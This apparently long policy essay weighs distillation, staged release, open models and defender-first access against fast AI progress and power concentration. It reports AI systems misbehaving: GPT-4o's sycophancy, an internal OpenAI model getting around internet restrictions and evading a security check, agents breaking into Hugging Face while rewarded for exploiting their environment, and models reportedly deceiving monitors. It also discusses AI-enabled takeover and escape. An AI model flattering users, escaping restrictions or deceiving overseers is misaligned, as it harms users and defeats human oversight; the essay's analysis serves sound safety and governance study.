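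Distillation now loosely means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it reduces the computing a developer needs several-fold, but not tenfold. It also takes surprisingly little data. Researchers have distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. However, very small models lose much of the stronger model's ability. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics test, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

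If distillation cut the computing needed to a quarter, the developer in the example would have to wait only about six months before starting its three-month training run. The leader's advantage would shrink from 18 months to nine, and a six-month pause would use up most of it.

Distillation doesn't require open weights, because a rival can train on answers from a public service. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this. Rivals with plenty of hardware do it too. Musk testified that it was "partly" true that xAI had used OpenAI's models to train its own, according to Slashdot's *Musk Concludes Testimony At OpenAI Trial*, which quotes CNBC. A developer can prevent distillation by limiting its strongest models to internal use or selected customers, but then the public loses access too.

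A thief who copied a model's weights would avoid the cost of training and need only enough hardware to run them. The thief could also remove the safeguards. Keeping research unpublished doesn't prevent this kind of theft. In Alexander's own comparison with nuclear weapons, the United States kept the plans secret and the Soviet Union stole them. Theft would also give careless people the model without giving the public any of the benefits of access.

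Open models that can do AI research would come closest to the situation Alexander feared in 2015. Chan and colleagues estimate that a developer with hardware on OpenAI's scale could run 20 million automated researchers. Someone with a thousandth of that hardware could run about 20,000, several times the research staff of a leading company today. Running them would leave very little computing power for experiments. Epoch AI also expects AI-driven research to widen the gap between rich and poor developers, because the rich can run more copies of better models. But the 20,000 automated researchers might still find ways to train a stronger model with less computing power.

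Governments with spare hardware could do more with such a model than hobbyists could. The forum post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models …* argues that Russia, Iran or North Korea may never train a frontier model, but could apply large computing resources and hacking expertise to a year-old open model. Whether a release helps the least careful developer therefore depends partly on how much AI research the model can do on hardware that developer already has. The original developer can test this before publishing the weights, which it cannot withdraw afterwards.

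## Staged release as a way to learn from use

Tests before release mostly find the faults that a developer thinks to look for. Supporters of staged release hope to find others by releasing AI in steps, with enough time between steps for the developer to observe how people use it, repair faults and apply the lessons to the next release. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment when each step is a new system. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on GPT-2, describes an earlier variant in which each step was a larger version of the same model.

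### How many cycles fit

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that there is no standard interval between release stages, but that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

The method's value therefore depends on how many cycles a developer can complete before a much more capable system arrives. Suppose a cycle takes three months and repairs half of the serious faults that remain. The table uses illustrative numbers to show what happens as the time between capability levels shrinks.

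| Time until the next level | Complete cycles | Serious faults left when the next level arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4 | 6% |
| 6 months | 2 | 25% |
| 3 months | 1 | 50% |
| 1 month | 0 | 100% |

If a takeoff passed through these four intervals in order, it would last 22 months and leave time for seven cycles. The first and weakest system would take up four of those cycles. Once levels are a month apart, the developer finishes repairing one system just as its third successor comes out.

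Even if users discover a new kind of fault late, the developer can still write a test for it and run that test on every later model. This helps only if later models show the fault in a form that the test can detect.

The developer can also wait. Two cycles take six months, so if the next level would otherwise be ready after one month, the developer has to hold it back for five. It would have to do the same at every level, which requires either a long lead or rivals who also wait.

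### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only a small version, because it feared that people would use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI wanted time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It released the full model nine months later. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger versions.

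| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Each step roughly doubled or tripled the model's size. The last step raised the credibility score by 0.19 points, compared with 0.65 for the step before. OpenAI said this small increase made it more inclined to release the full version.

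OpenAI also looked for signs of misuse and gave four research organisations access to the full model before its release. Cornell studied whether people believed the model's text. In one group of readers, 72% found articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though some of the GPT-2 articles were hand-picked. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda for their ideologies. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas studied how well software could recognise text from retrained versions of the model.

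Detection was a possible defence, but the work on it showed that OpenAI's own detector recognised only about 95% of the text that the full model produced. OpenAI thought a practical detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. If 1% of the texts on a website came from GPT-2 and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, people would have written about five out of six of the flagged texts.

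By November OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no strong evidence of misuse. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. Spammers and propagandists have good reason to hide what they do, so the finding is better evidence about obvious misuse than about misuse in general.

Other developers caught up while OpenAI was monitoring its staged release of GPT-2. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, and the chip designer Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes an independent researcher who announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and intended to release it. By November, others had released larger language models. OpenAI still kept to its schedule, to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

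GPT-2 was an easy case in one respect, because OpenAI had already built the largest version when it released the smallest. It knew what the final release would be and could decide when to make it. With iterative deployment, the next system is still under development while people study the current one, and the next system may have abilities that nobody has seen yet.

Jack Clark worked on GPT-2 before he co-founded Anthropic. Looking back, in remarks that Willison quotes, he says it is hard to predict when harms from the misuse of language models will happen, at what scale and how severe they will be. He sees this as a problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify policy today. The same difficulty is also a reason to observe actual use, provided the first harms are small enough to learn from.

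### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI said it wanted to deploy less powerful systems first to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. It said a gradual transition would let people try the systems, adapt the economy and put regulation in place while the stakes were relatively low. It also thought planning would be very difficult without this experience, because most expert predictions had been wrong so far.

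OpenAI considered a slower takeoff easier to make safe, but it did not assume that takeoff would be slow. It thought AI that accelerates its own progress might cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and that even a transition that started slowly would probably be fast in its final stages. In that case, developers would gain most of their experience before they needed it most. OpenAI suggested that developers might have to coordinate to slow down at critical points.

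OpenAI also said it would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if the harms of deployment came to outweigh the benefits, for example because it empowered malicious actors or accelerated an unsafe race. But it did not specify what evidence would show that this had happened.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, argues that whether deployment helps safety depends on whether AI progresses in one jump or gradually. OpenAI wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a single jump from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, developers can only practise for the jump by treating current systems with more caution than their apparent power calls for, as OpenAI said it did with GPT-2. OpenAI wrote that it now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, deployment helps safety because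 developers learn from the current system how to make the next one safe.

These two cases leave out progress that is smooth but very fast. If AI reached a new level every month without jumps, OpenAI would call the world continuous, but no developer could complete a three-month cycle before the next level. Developers would have to slow down to learn from each system, which would still be a sensible aim. Until they did, extra caution with each system would make as much sense as in a discontinuous world.

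OpenAI described lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones. If a model's risks became unacceptable, the company might test it in a controlled setting, offer it only to trusted users, or release tools and technologies the model had developed, rather than the model itself.

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that iterative deployment was helpful at the time but expected more abrupt changes than OpenAI did. He argued that precautions that suit one model may not work for the next, and that new capabilities could make the same failure much more dangerous. He thought iterative deployment could be great only if developers used it partly to find out when to stop. He also thought developers could be bolder with models hosted on their own servers than with open weights, because hosting gives them more options if something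 goes wrong.

### Brundage's objection

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, took part in the discussions about how to release GPT-2 and later accused the company of rewriting that history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He argued that the 2019 release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, and many security experts had thanked it for its caution. He said that none of this depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he also pointed out that many experts considered the caution appropriate given what people knew at the time.

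OpenAI's posts from 2019 support his account of the process. They describe four releases, outside research between them, and a plan that OpenAI could have changed if the findings had been bad. The lack of visible misuse doesn't show that the caution was a mistake, because even releases with a one-in-ten chance of serious harm would go well nine times out of ten without any precautions.

Brundage worried more about what OpenAI's version of events would mean for future models. He thought the company was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. That standard would be especially risky in a fast takeoff, because gathering that evidence might take several months.

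Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often, with minor changes each time. He doubted that the changes between OpenAI's systems would always be so small. If the changes are larger, a developer may complete several cycles on one model and still learn little about the next.

### What public use found in GPT-4o

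In April 2025, users discovered a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed. An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, had made it sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when it should have disagreed. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of the model supporting delusions and destructive ideas.

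According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began to roll out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version. This took about 24 hours, so the repair was complete about five days after the first users received the update.

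OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before the full release, and they seemed to like it. But this stage measured whether users were pleased, and a flattering model pleases people. Training probably had the same problem, because OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the users' response.

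A small early release can miss a fault if the developer measures the wrong thing or gives access to the wrong people. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommends that a neutral third party decide who gets early access. That party could choose people who are likely to encounter unusual problems. The arrangement would also reassure auditors that the developer could not withdraw their access to punish critical findings.

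The repair took only five days because OpenAI went back to an older version. Preventing a recurrence took more work. OpenAI set out to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. It also learned that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A laboratory test would have been unlikely to reveal this, because it was a change in how people used the product.

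The public bore the harm from the GPT-4o update that led to this lesson. ChatGPT had about 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). Even if the update had harmed only one in 100,000 of them, that would have been 5,000 people.

### Faults that appeared before any release

Developers can also learn from use without giving the public access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work on one task for very long periods. OpenAI let a limited group of employees use it under monitoring, and they found faults that existing tests had missed.

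In one case, OpenAI told the model to report the results of an experiment only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. But the public benchmark the model was working on came with instructions to post results on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model followed those instructions, and after an hour it had found a way around the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. In another case, the model evaded a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem.

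OpenAI paused access and turned these incidents into new tests. It trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks and built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, because each action may look harmless by itself. When OpenAI recreated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of its unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access. OpenAI was able to observe these problems and improve its safeguards without a public release.

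The next day, 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a computer-security test. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out that the public had never had access to the models in either case. One was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards, and another was an internal research model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the research model was mainly responsible for the break-in.

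OpenAI had seen parts of the problem before the break-in but did not fix it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour that led to the break-in had emerged more than two months earlier. In May an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the makeshift message board and found that some agents had reached the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI also found that its training may have reinforced the behaviour. In one training run, agents increasingly probed and exploited parts of their environment when their usual tools were unavailable or broken, and they sometimes received rewards after doing so.

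This failure makes the three-month cycle in the example look optimistic. A developer can have the evidence for weeks without recognising what it means. During a fast takeoff, staff would have more AI activity to investigate and less time for each warning.

Internal testing was more successful in September 2026, when OpenAI found faults in its GPT-6.1 Astra model and decided not to release it. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it told users about its work. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* adds that it was worse than its predecessor in both respects.

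OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) sets out a process with separate stages for research, internal use and external use. A model must pass a safety review before advancing to the next stage. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal use that involves tools. It says the new requirements slow its releases. Slower releases leave more time for testing, but the next capability level arrives later only if OpenAI also slows development of new models, as it has sometimes done by pausing training.

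Internal use seems well suited to finding faults in how an AI agent carries out long tasks, because a developer's own staff can set such tasks. It is less suited to finding faults that depend on how millions of different people respond to a model, as the sycophancy case did. Learning from use is therefore a much stronger argument for public access when the faults are of the second kind.

### Where learning from use breaks down

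Rare harms are hard to find in small trials. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in a million. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations have a 1% chance of seeing it, and they would need about three million for a 95% chance. If 500 million people each had one conversation a day, the fault would appear about 500 times a day, so public use would expose it quickly if people recognised and reported it. Public use is a good way to find faults that produce bad jokes or wrong dates, but the risk is unacceptable when a fault could help somebody start an epidemic.

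Some faults appear only once models are more capable. OpenAI's earlier models had faced the same conflicting instructions as in the GitHub case but gave up because they could not find a way onto the internet. More use of those models would not have shown what a more persistent one would do. Observation may also become less reliable as models improve. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises Axios interviews in which people familiar with internal discussions said models increasingly conceal their reasoning. The most advanced internal systems reportedly give deceptive explanations to satisfy human monitors. If so, a series of releases without visible faults would be weaker evidence that each new model is safe.

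Finally, staged release requires that the developer can survive its first failure and reverse it. In 2022 Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, by offering it on a hosted service. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later, and the company lost control over the remaining stages. OpenAI had a harmless version of the same problem when its long-horizon model posted a benchmark submission to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the model's method and used it in their own record attempts.

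OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o because it still controlled the servers running the new version. It could not undo the harm this way if a model copied itself to computers elsewhere, or if someone used a model's advice to release a pathogen. A developer has to prevent such failures before the first release, or before a test begins if the model could cause them by escaping from it.

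## Many AI systems as a check on the strongest one

OpenAI could withdraw the faulty GPT-4o because it controlled the servers. The same control lets a company decide who may use its AI and for what. In 2015 OpenAI's founders worried that one company or person might hold this power alone. In their interview with Steven Levy, which Slate Star Codex quotes, Elon Musk said people disagreed about whether the world should have many AIs or a small number, and that "probably many is good". Sam Altman said most humans are good and together can contain a Dr. Evil, and he hoped many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He added that nothing could counteract a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else.

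Alexander replied that both sides talked about using a superintelligence as if it were a microwave. He wrote that if anybody could control the first superintelligence, that would be more than people had any right to expect. Even if people can control their AI systems, it isn't obvious that many weaker systems can hold back a stronger one.

### Numbers against strength

People can usually restrain a violent neighbour because nobody is stronger than twenty others put together. Rival AI systems could restrain the strongest one in the same way only if they are close to it in capability and have enough computing power to run. Defence also can't be much harder than attack.

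A rough inequality combines these conditions. Let N be the number of rivals who act together, w the strength of each as a fraction of the leader's, and k the effort that defence takes for each unit of effort spent on attack. The rivals can hold off the leader if

N × w > k.

A rival's strength depends on the quality of its model and the hardware available to run it. Twenty rivals that are each half as strong as the leader have ten times the leader's strength combined, so they can defend themselves even if defence takes five times as much effort as attack. If each has only a tenth of the leader's strength, their combined strength is twice the leader's, which is too little for the same defence.

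For some weapons, k could be very high. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that attacking with a swarm of drones currently costs far less than defending against one. They calculate that a deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth could fit inside a single large aircraft hangar. If defence took 100 times the effort of attack, twenty rivals, each as strong as the leader, could not stop its attack. In computer security and biology, the balance also depends on whether defenders get new AI systems before attackers do.

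The inequality assumes that strengths add up, which is doubtful when the gap in ability is large. A thousand chess beginners who consult one another will still lose to a grandmaster. The inequality also counts only rivals that oppose the leader, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 cooperated instead of restraining one another. Copies of one model are likely to share its faults, so a million downloads of the same open model provide far fewer than a million independent checks.

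### How acceleration widens a fixed lag

The time by which a group's best available model trails the best model in existence is its frontier lag. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index. The top score on the index rises by about 14 points a year, so a lag of four months is worth

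14 × 4/12 ≈ 4.7 points.

If progress became ten times as fast and open models still trailed by four months, they would be

140 × 4/12 ≈ 47 points

behind. GPT-4 scored 126 when it came out in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a difference of 41 points. The best open model would then be further behind the best closed one than GPT-4 is behind Astra.

The table repeats the calculation for longer lags. Alexander's 2026 estimate for open models is about six months, and some earlier estimates were a year or more.

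| Lag | Gap at today's pace | Gap at twice the pace | Gap at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.7 points | 9.3 points | 47 points |
| 6 months | 7 points | 14 points | 70 points |
| 12 months | 14 points | 28 points | 140 points |

The four-month figure may be too low for this purpose. Epoch AI also measured an average gap of 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which is almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points. The lag also varies by skill. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (October 2026), open models trail by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. If progress were ten times faster than today, even a three-month lag would mean a gap of 35 points.

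These estimates leave out models that companies have not yet shown to outsiders. Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that a new capability exists for three to nine months before a company announces it. If so, an open model four months behind the public frontier is seven to 13 months behind the best model in existence.

The calculation assumes that the lag stays the same in calendar time. The lag could shrink if the followers also used AI to speed up their research. If every developer became ten times as fast, four months of catching up would take 12 days and the gap would stay below 5 points. But followers would still have to wait for training runs and new chips, and the leader could run more automated researchers. The lag could also grow if the leader released fewer models, because its rivals would then have less to copy or distil. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), Alexander expects AI companies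 to release few new models during an intelligence explosion because they would rather spend the resources on faster progress.

It also assumes that the index remains meaningful far above today's scores. Nobody knows what a model 47 points above Astra could do. The comparison with GPT-4 gives a rough sense of the gap, but index points don't measure how much power a system would give its owner.

MacAskill and Moorhouse show the same effect without an index. They imagine two economies on the same growth path, with economy A one unit of time ahead of economy B. If both grow at a steady percentage rate, so that size is e^t, A is always about 2.7 times as large as B. If growth accelerates and size is e^(t²), the ratio between them is

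e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1).

A is then about 20 times as large as B when t is 1 and about 150 times as large when t is 2. This ratio grows even though B follows the same path as A, always exactly one unit of time behind.

The worked case by Chan and colleagues, in which progress is ten times as fast 17 months after full automation, gives a similar result for AI software. If a rival with the same hardware follows this path four months behind the leader, its software is a little more than half as good as the leader's at the start and about a seventeenth as good after 17 months.

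Rival companies are closer to the leader than most open models are. In Epoch AI's table, the best models released by the end of April 2026 scored 159.4 for OpenAI, 156.6 for Google, 156.2 for Anthropic and 155.1 for Meta. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6. So for now, these companies are better placed to check one another than the public is to check any of them. But if each company stayed the same number of months behind OpenAI while progress became ten times as fast, the 4-point gap between OpenAI and Meta would grow to about 42 points.

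### The same model on unequal hardware

Giving everyone the best model would close the gap in capability but not the gap in computing power. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's hardware could run roughly 20 million automated researchers. If a household could run ten with the same model, two million households would have to work together to match that number.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, compares AI with early computers in *All Watched Over* (July 2026). In the 1960s computers were large machines made by companies such as IBM, and many people on the left saw them as part of the military-industrial complex. The hobbyists who wanted to use computers for liberation in the 1970s needed small, cheap machines, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer. AI systems and their data centres are instead getting larger, because developers make AI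 more capable by using more chips, data and electricity. Barak worries that the few who can afford such systems will capture all the economic value the systems create.

Some advocates of openness accept that publishing models is not enough. Konwinski writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that training a new frontier model now costs billions of dollars in total, and that the universities that made many of the field's basic discoveries can hardly use the systems built on them. He proposes a shared research institution with its own frontier-scale computing power, paid for by governments, philanthropists and companies. He concedes that it would not match the budgets of the largest AI companies, but hopes it would pursue safety methods and designs that they overlook. It could find faults and train independent experts, but would be much less useful as a counterweight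 if the leading AI developer used its AI to seize power.

Another problem is that a company renting out a model can limit what its customers do with it. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy under which a product could silently give worse answers when a user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. Public access to a rented model may help people check a government or another company, but it is a weak check on the model's own provider.

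### The danger of restricting access

In 2015 Alexander saw little need for AI systems to balance one another. He wrote that a government would probably act if it noticed that someone had become, say, a quarter as powerful as itself, which would make wide access unnecessary in a slow takeoff. A person with an AI could overpower the government only by becoming stronger too quickly for it to respond, and OpenAI's plan for wide access would also fail in a takeoff that fast.

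Alexander's dilemma relies on the government as the check, but the people who seize power might already run the government. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even dictators need supporters to administer the state and put down uprisings, and that those supporters can abandon them. Leaders with an obedient army of drones and robots would no longer depend on such supporters. Others might also take over this army with hidden instructions or a cyberattack, and a company at the technological frontier might even build a new one.

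Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote a 2025 report on such cases, *AI-Enabled Coups*. Chan and colleagues cite it for the point that automating key functions of the state could let someone seize or consolidate power with less human cooperation. For example, if a plot needs 100 people and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing or reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 0.6%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance is about 60%.

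Chan and colleagues extend the worry to relations between countries and companies. They argue that existing checks on power work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent this. People with secret access to the strongest systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers. Spreading AI to more actors could preserve some checks, though Chan and colleagues don't claim that it certainly would.

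MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that people could seize power with AI of intermediate ability before an AI could do so on its own, because the AI would be helping people who already had power. If that happened, a later superintelligence would not undo the takeover, because the people who had seized power would control it. Restricting access to prevent an AI takeover could therefore make a human takeover easier while people can still control their systems.

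Barak argues against central control on grounds of liberty. He works on AI safety and accepts that the risks are real, but writes that governments have used other real threats, such as Soviet spies in the McCarthy period, to take away freedoms. He thinks that pursuing perfect safety would fail and would take away people's liberty. In his view "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence", including the AI itself, however well its developers train it. He also doubts that a group can take central control during a dangerous period and then deliver a decentralised future, because bloody revolutions often lead to authoritarian governments. Barak wrote the post after a discussion with Altman but says the views are his own.

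This check doesn't require giving everyone unrestricted access to the strongest model. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a range of possibilities for who might have superintelligent assistance, from only the leaders of AI companies to anyone who downloads the weights. They want as many actors as possible to have it without increasing other catastrophic risks, and would withhold dangerous knowledge such as how to design a bioweapon. They also want democratic countries to divide data centres and the production of essential chip components among themselves, which would spread computing power as well as access.

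Chan and colleagues want citizens and civil society to have timely access to AI systems that can help them detect, document and contest unlawful uses of AI. Those systems may not need to match the strongest one. A journalist could use a weaker model to search thousands of public contracts for signs that a ministry had secretly bought an AI system. But the discovery would matter only if a court, a parliament or the voters could still stop the ministry from using it.

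### The case for keeping access unequal

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, supports equal access only once the greatest danger has passed. He explained this in comments on a draft of OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Altman sent him before publishing it in 2023. The draft said, in a sentence Altman left unchanged, that the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance should all be "widely and fairly shared". Soares fully agreed about the benefits. But he guessed that early AGIs would be able to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, so giving everyone equal access sounded to him like putting "a nuclear bomb in every household". He thought it critical that AGI be similarly available to all once the world had left this period of acute risk.

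Soares wrote that he opposed any small cabal exerting direct personal control over the world in the meantime, though he accepted that people might build defensive technology in secret to gain time. He preferred that governments build it because they are at least partly legitimate.

The difficulty with Soares's position is the step from unequal to equal access. Somebody has to decide when the acute risk is over, and the people with exclusive access would have the power and a motive to say that it isn't. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain why promises to share need to come early. While nobody knows who will win, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it, so both could gain from a binding agreement. After one of them has won, it no longer has that reason to share. Soares's two stages would therefore require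 an agreement made before the dangerous period began, which others could enforce against the winner.

A different objection is that open models would be too weak to matter. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and three others published in April 2025, describes an intelligence explosion lasting a year or two. Alexander explains that in the scenario, the leading companies' systems are also a year or two ahead of the best open ones. When the leaders' AIs pass human level, the open models are therefore only somewhat better than the best AIs of 2025. He concludes that they are no effective check on a superintelligence. He also expects companies to face pressure to stop publishing models once AI becomes good at hacking, which would leave open models further behind.

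*It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models …* criticizes the scenario for leaving out open models almost entirely. In the discussion under the post, a co-author of the scenario, apparently Kokotajlo, replied that during an intelligence explosion a year is "so long that it means irrelevance". The critic asked how a model that could end the human species in 2028 could be harmless in 2029, when anyone could download its equal. The co-author answered that by then the leaders would have an army of superintelligences in the economy and the military, which could probably find and shut down a terrorist group using an open model, though he said he wasn't confident about this.

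If this reply is right, open models lose most of their danger and most of their value as a check. An army that can find every terrorist group can also find every dissident group. Everyone else's safety would then depend on who commands the army and whether they actually control it.

By Epoch AI's figures, open models were about four months behind the leading models in 2026, less than the year or two assumed in *AI 2027*. If an intelligence explosion takes a year and that lag holds, open models at the end of the year will match what the leaders had after eight months, rather than what they had before it started. This is still a large disadvantage if most of the progress comes in the last four months. But if somebody is still publishing open models, the people who run them would have strong systems for part of the takeoff.

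Alexander takes a more relaxed view of open models in his 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten. He supposes that the big companies have learned to align their AIs while open models remain dangerous. The aligned systems would then have about six months to warn people, prepare and plan, and he expects them to have the advantage even after that. This reverses Altman's 2015 picture, since a few strong AIs would be restraining many weaker ones.

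The same six-month lead makes open models a poor check on the companies. If AI progressed at ten times today's pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's rate. That would help the companies' systems contain a dangerous open model, but it would also make it harder for the public to resist the companies. Alexander's reassurance depends on the companies' AIs being aligned, which he assumes, and on the companies using them well. He recognises the second problem, writing that open weights are the only way for an AI to be truly the user's property and could make the difference between living as "free yeomen" and as "corporate serfs". He thinks there are ways to avoid serfdom without open weights, but that they are fewer and harder.

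### Disagreements of fact and of value

Evidence could settle much of this dispute. Researchers can measure whether the frontier lag stays constant in calendar time as AI does more of the research, or shrinks because followers speed up too. They can also track who owns the computing power. If the lag shrank in step with the acceleration, the main reason for calling open models irrelevant would disappear, but Soares's worry would become more serious because more people would have systems close to the strongest. Other questions will be harder to answer in time. Nobody can be sure in advance whether defences will keep up with attacks that use technologies that don't exist yet, or whether the companies will be able to control their own systems.

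People could agree on all these facts and still disagree about access, because they weigh the possible disasters differently. In 2015 Alexander wrote that he would prefer constitutional limited government to rule by Google, but that rule by Google would be far less bad than the probable destruction of humanity. Barak puts much more weight on liberty and self-government, and regards rule by a benevolent AI as another form of dictatorship.

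Suppose that everyone agrees on the effects of a policy of wide access. It raises the chance of human extinction by two percentage points and lowers the chance of a permanent dictatorship by ten. If extinction counts as 1 and dictatorship as v, the policy does more good than harm when

10 × v > 2,

or when v is above 0.2. Someone who thinks permanent dictatorship is half as bad as extinction should support the policy, and someone who thinks it is a tenth as bad should oppose it. The percentages are invented, and a faster takeoff could change both of them. If open models fell too far behind to restrain anyone, the ten points might drop to one. Even a person who considered dictatorship as bad as extinction would then have to oppose the policy, unless the extra risk of extinction fell below one point as well.

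## Giving defenders access first

Under trusted access, a developer first offers a model with a dangerous capability to vetted users, such as the companies that write widely used software, rather than withholding it or releasing it to everyone at once. These users find and fix weaknesses that attackers could find with the same model. The capability then spreads, either because the developer releases it or others build their own. If the defenders have finished by then, most of the flaws that attackers could have exploited with it will be gone.

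Defenders can benefit in this way even if the public never gets a system as strong as the leader's. But they have to finish their repairs before rivals or open-weight developers catch up.

### The adaptation buffer

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this head start an adaptation buffer. It is the period when people know what malicious users will soon be able to do with AI, but those users can't do it yet. Toner was replying to a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that proposed keeping dangerous AI from malicious actors by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into the models. She accepts that the danger is real but thinks trying to restrict access indefinitely would fail and damage freedom.

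Toner's reason is that the computing power needed to reach any given level of ability keeps falling. At the recent rate of a halving every 4.5 months, a developer could train an equally capable model two years later with about a fortieth of the computing power. A government can keep track of the few companies that train the strongest models, but it will struggle to track everyone who could reach a fixed level, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. Toner imagines a world in which making a nuclear bomb took less and less uranium. Eventually the authorities would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

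Toner thinks developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, so that preparation starts before any model has them. She thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to do this.

*Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed a similar idea for computer security. It called for "differential access", which means shaping access to AI so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. The IAPS summary recommends promoting lower-risk capabilities widely and distributing medium-risk ones under control, with priority for some defenders. The report also suggested small coalitions between AI developers and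 organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which could use AI to test and repair software that many others depend on. All three joined such a coalition less than a year later.

### Repair time against the lead

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has estimated how long the head start lasts in computer security. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that leading open-weight models in 2026 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

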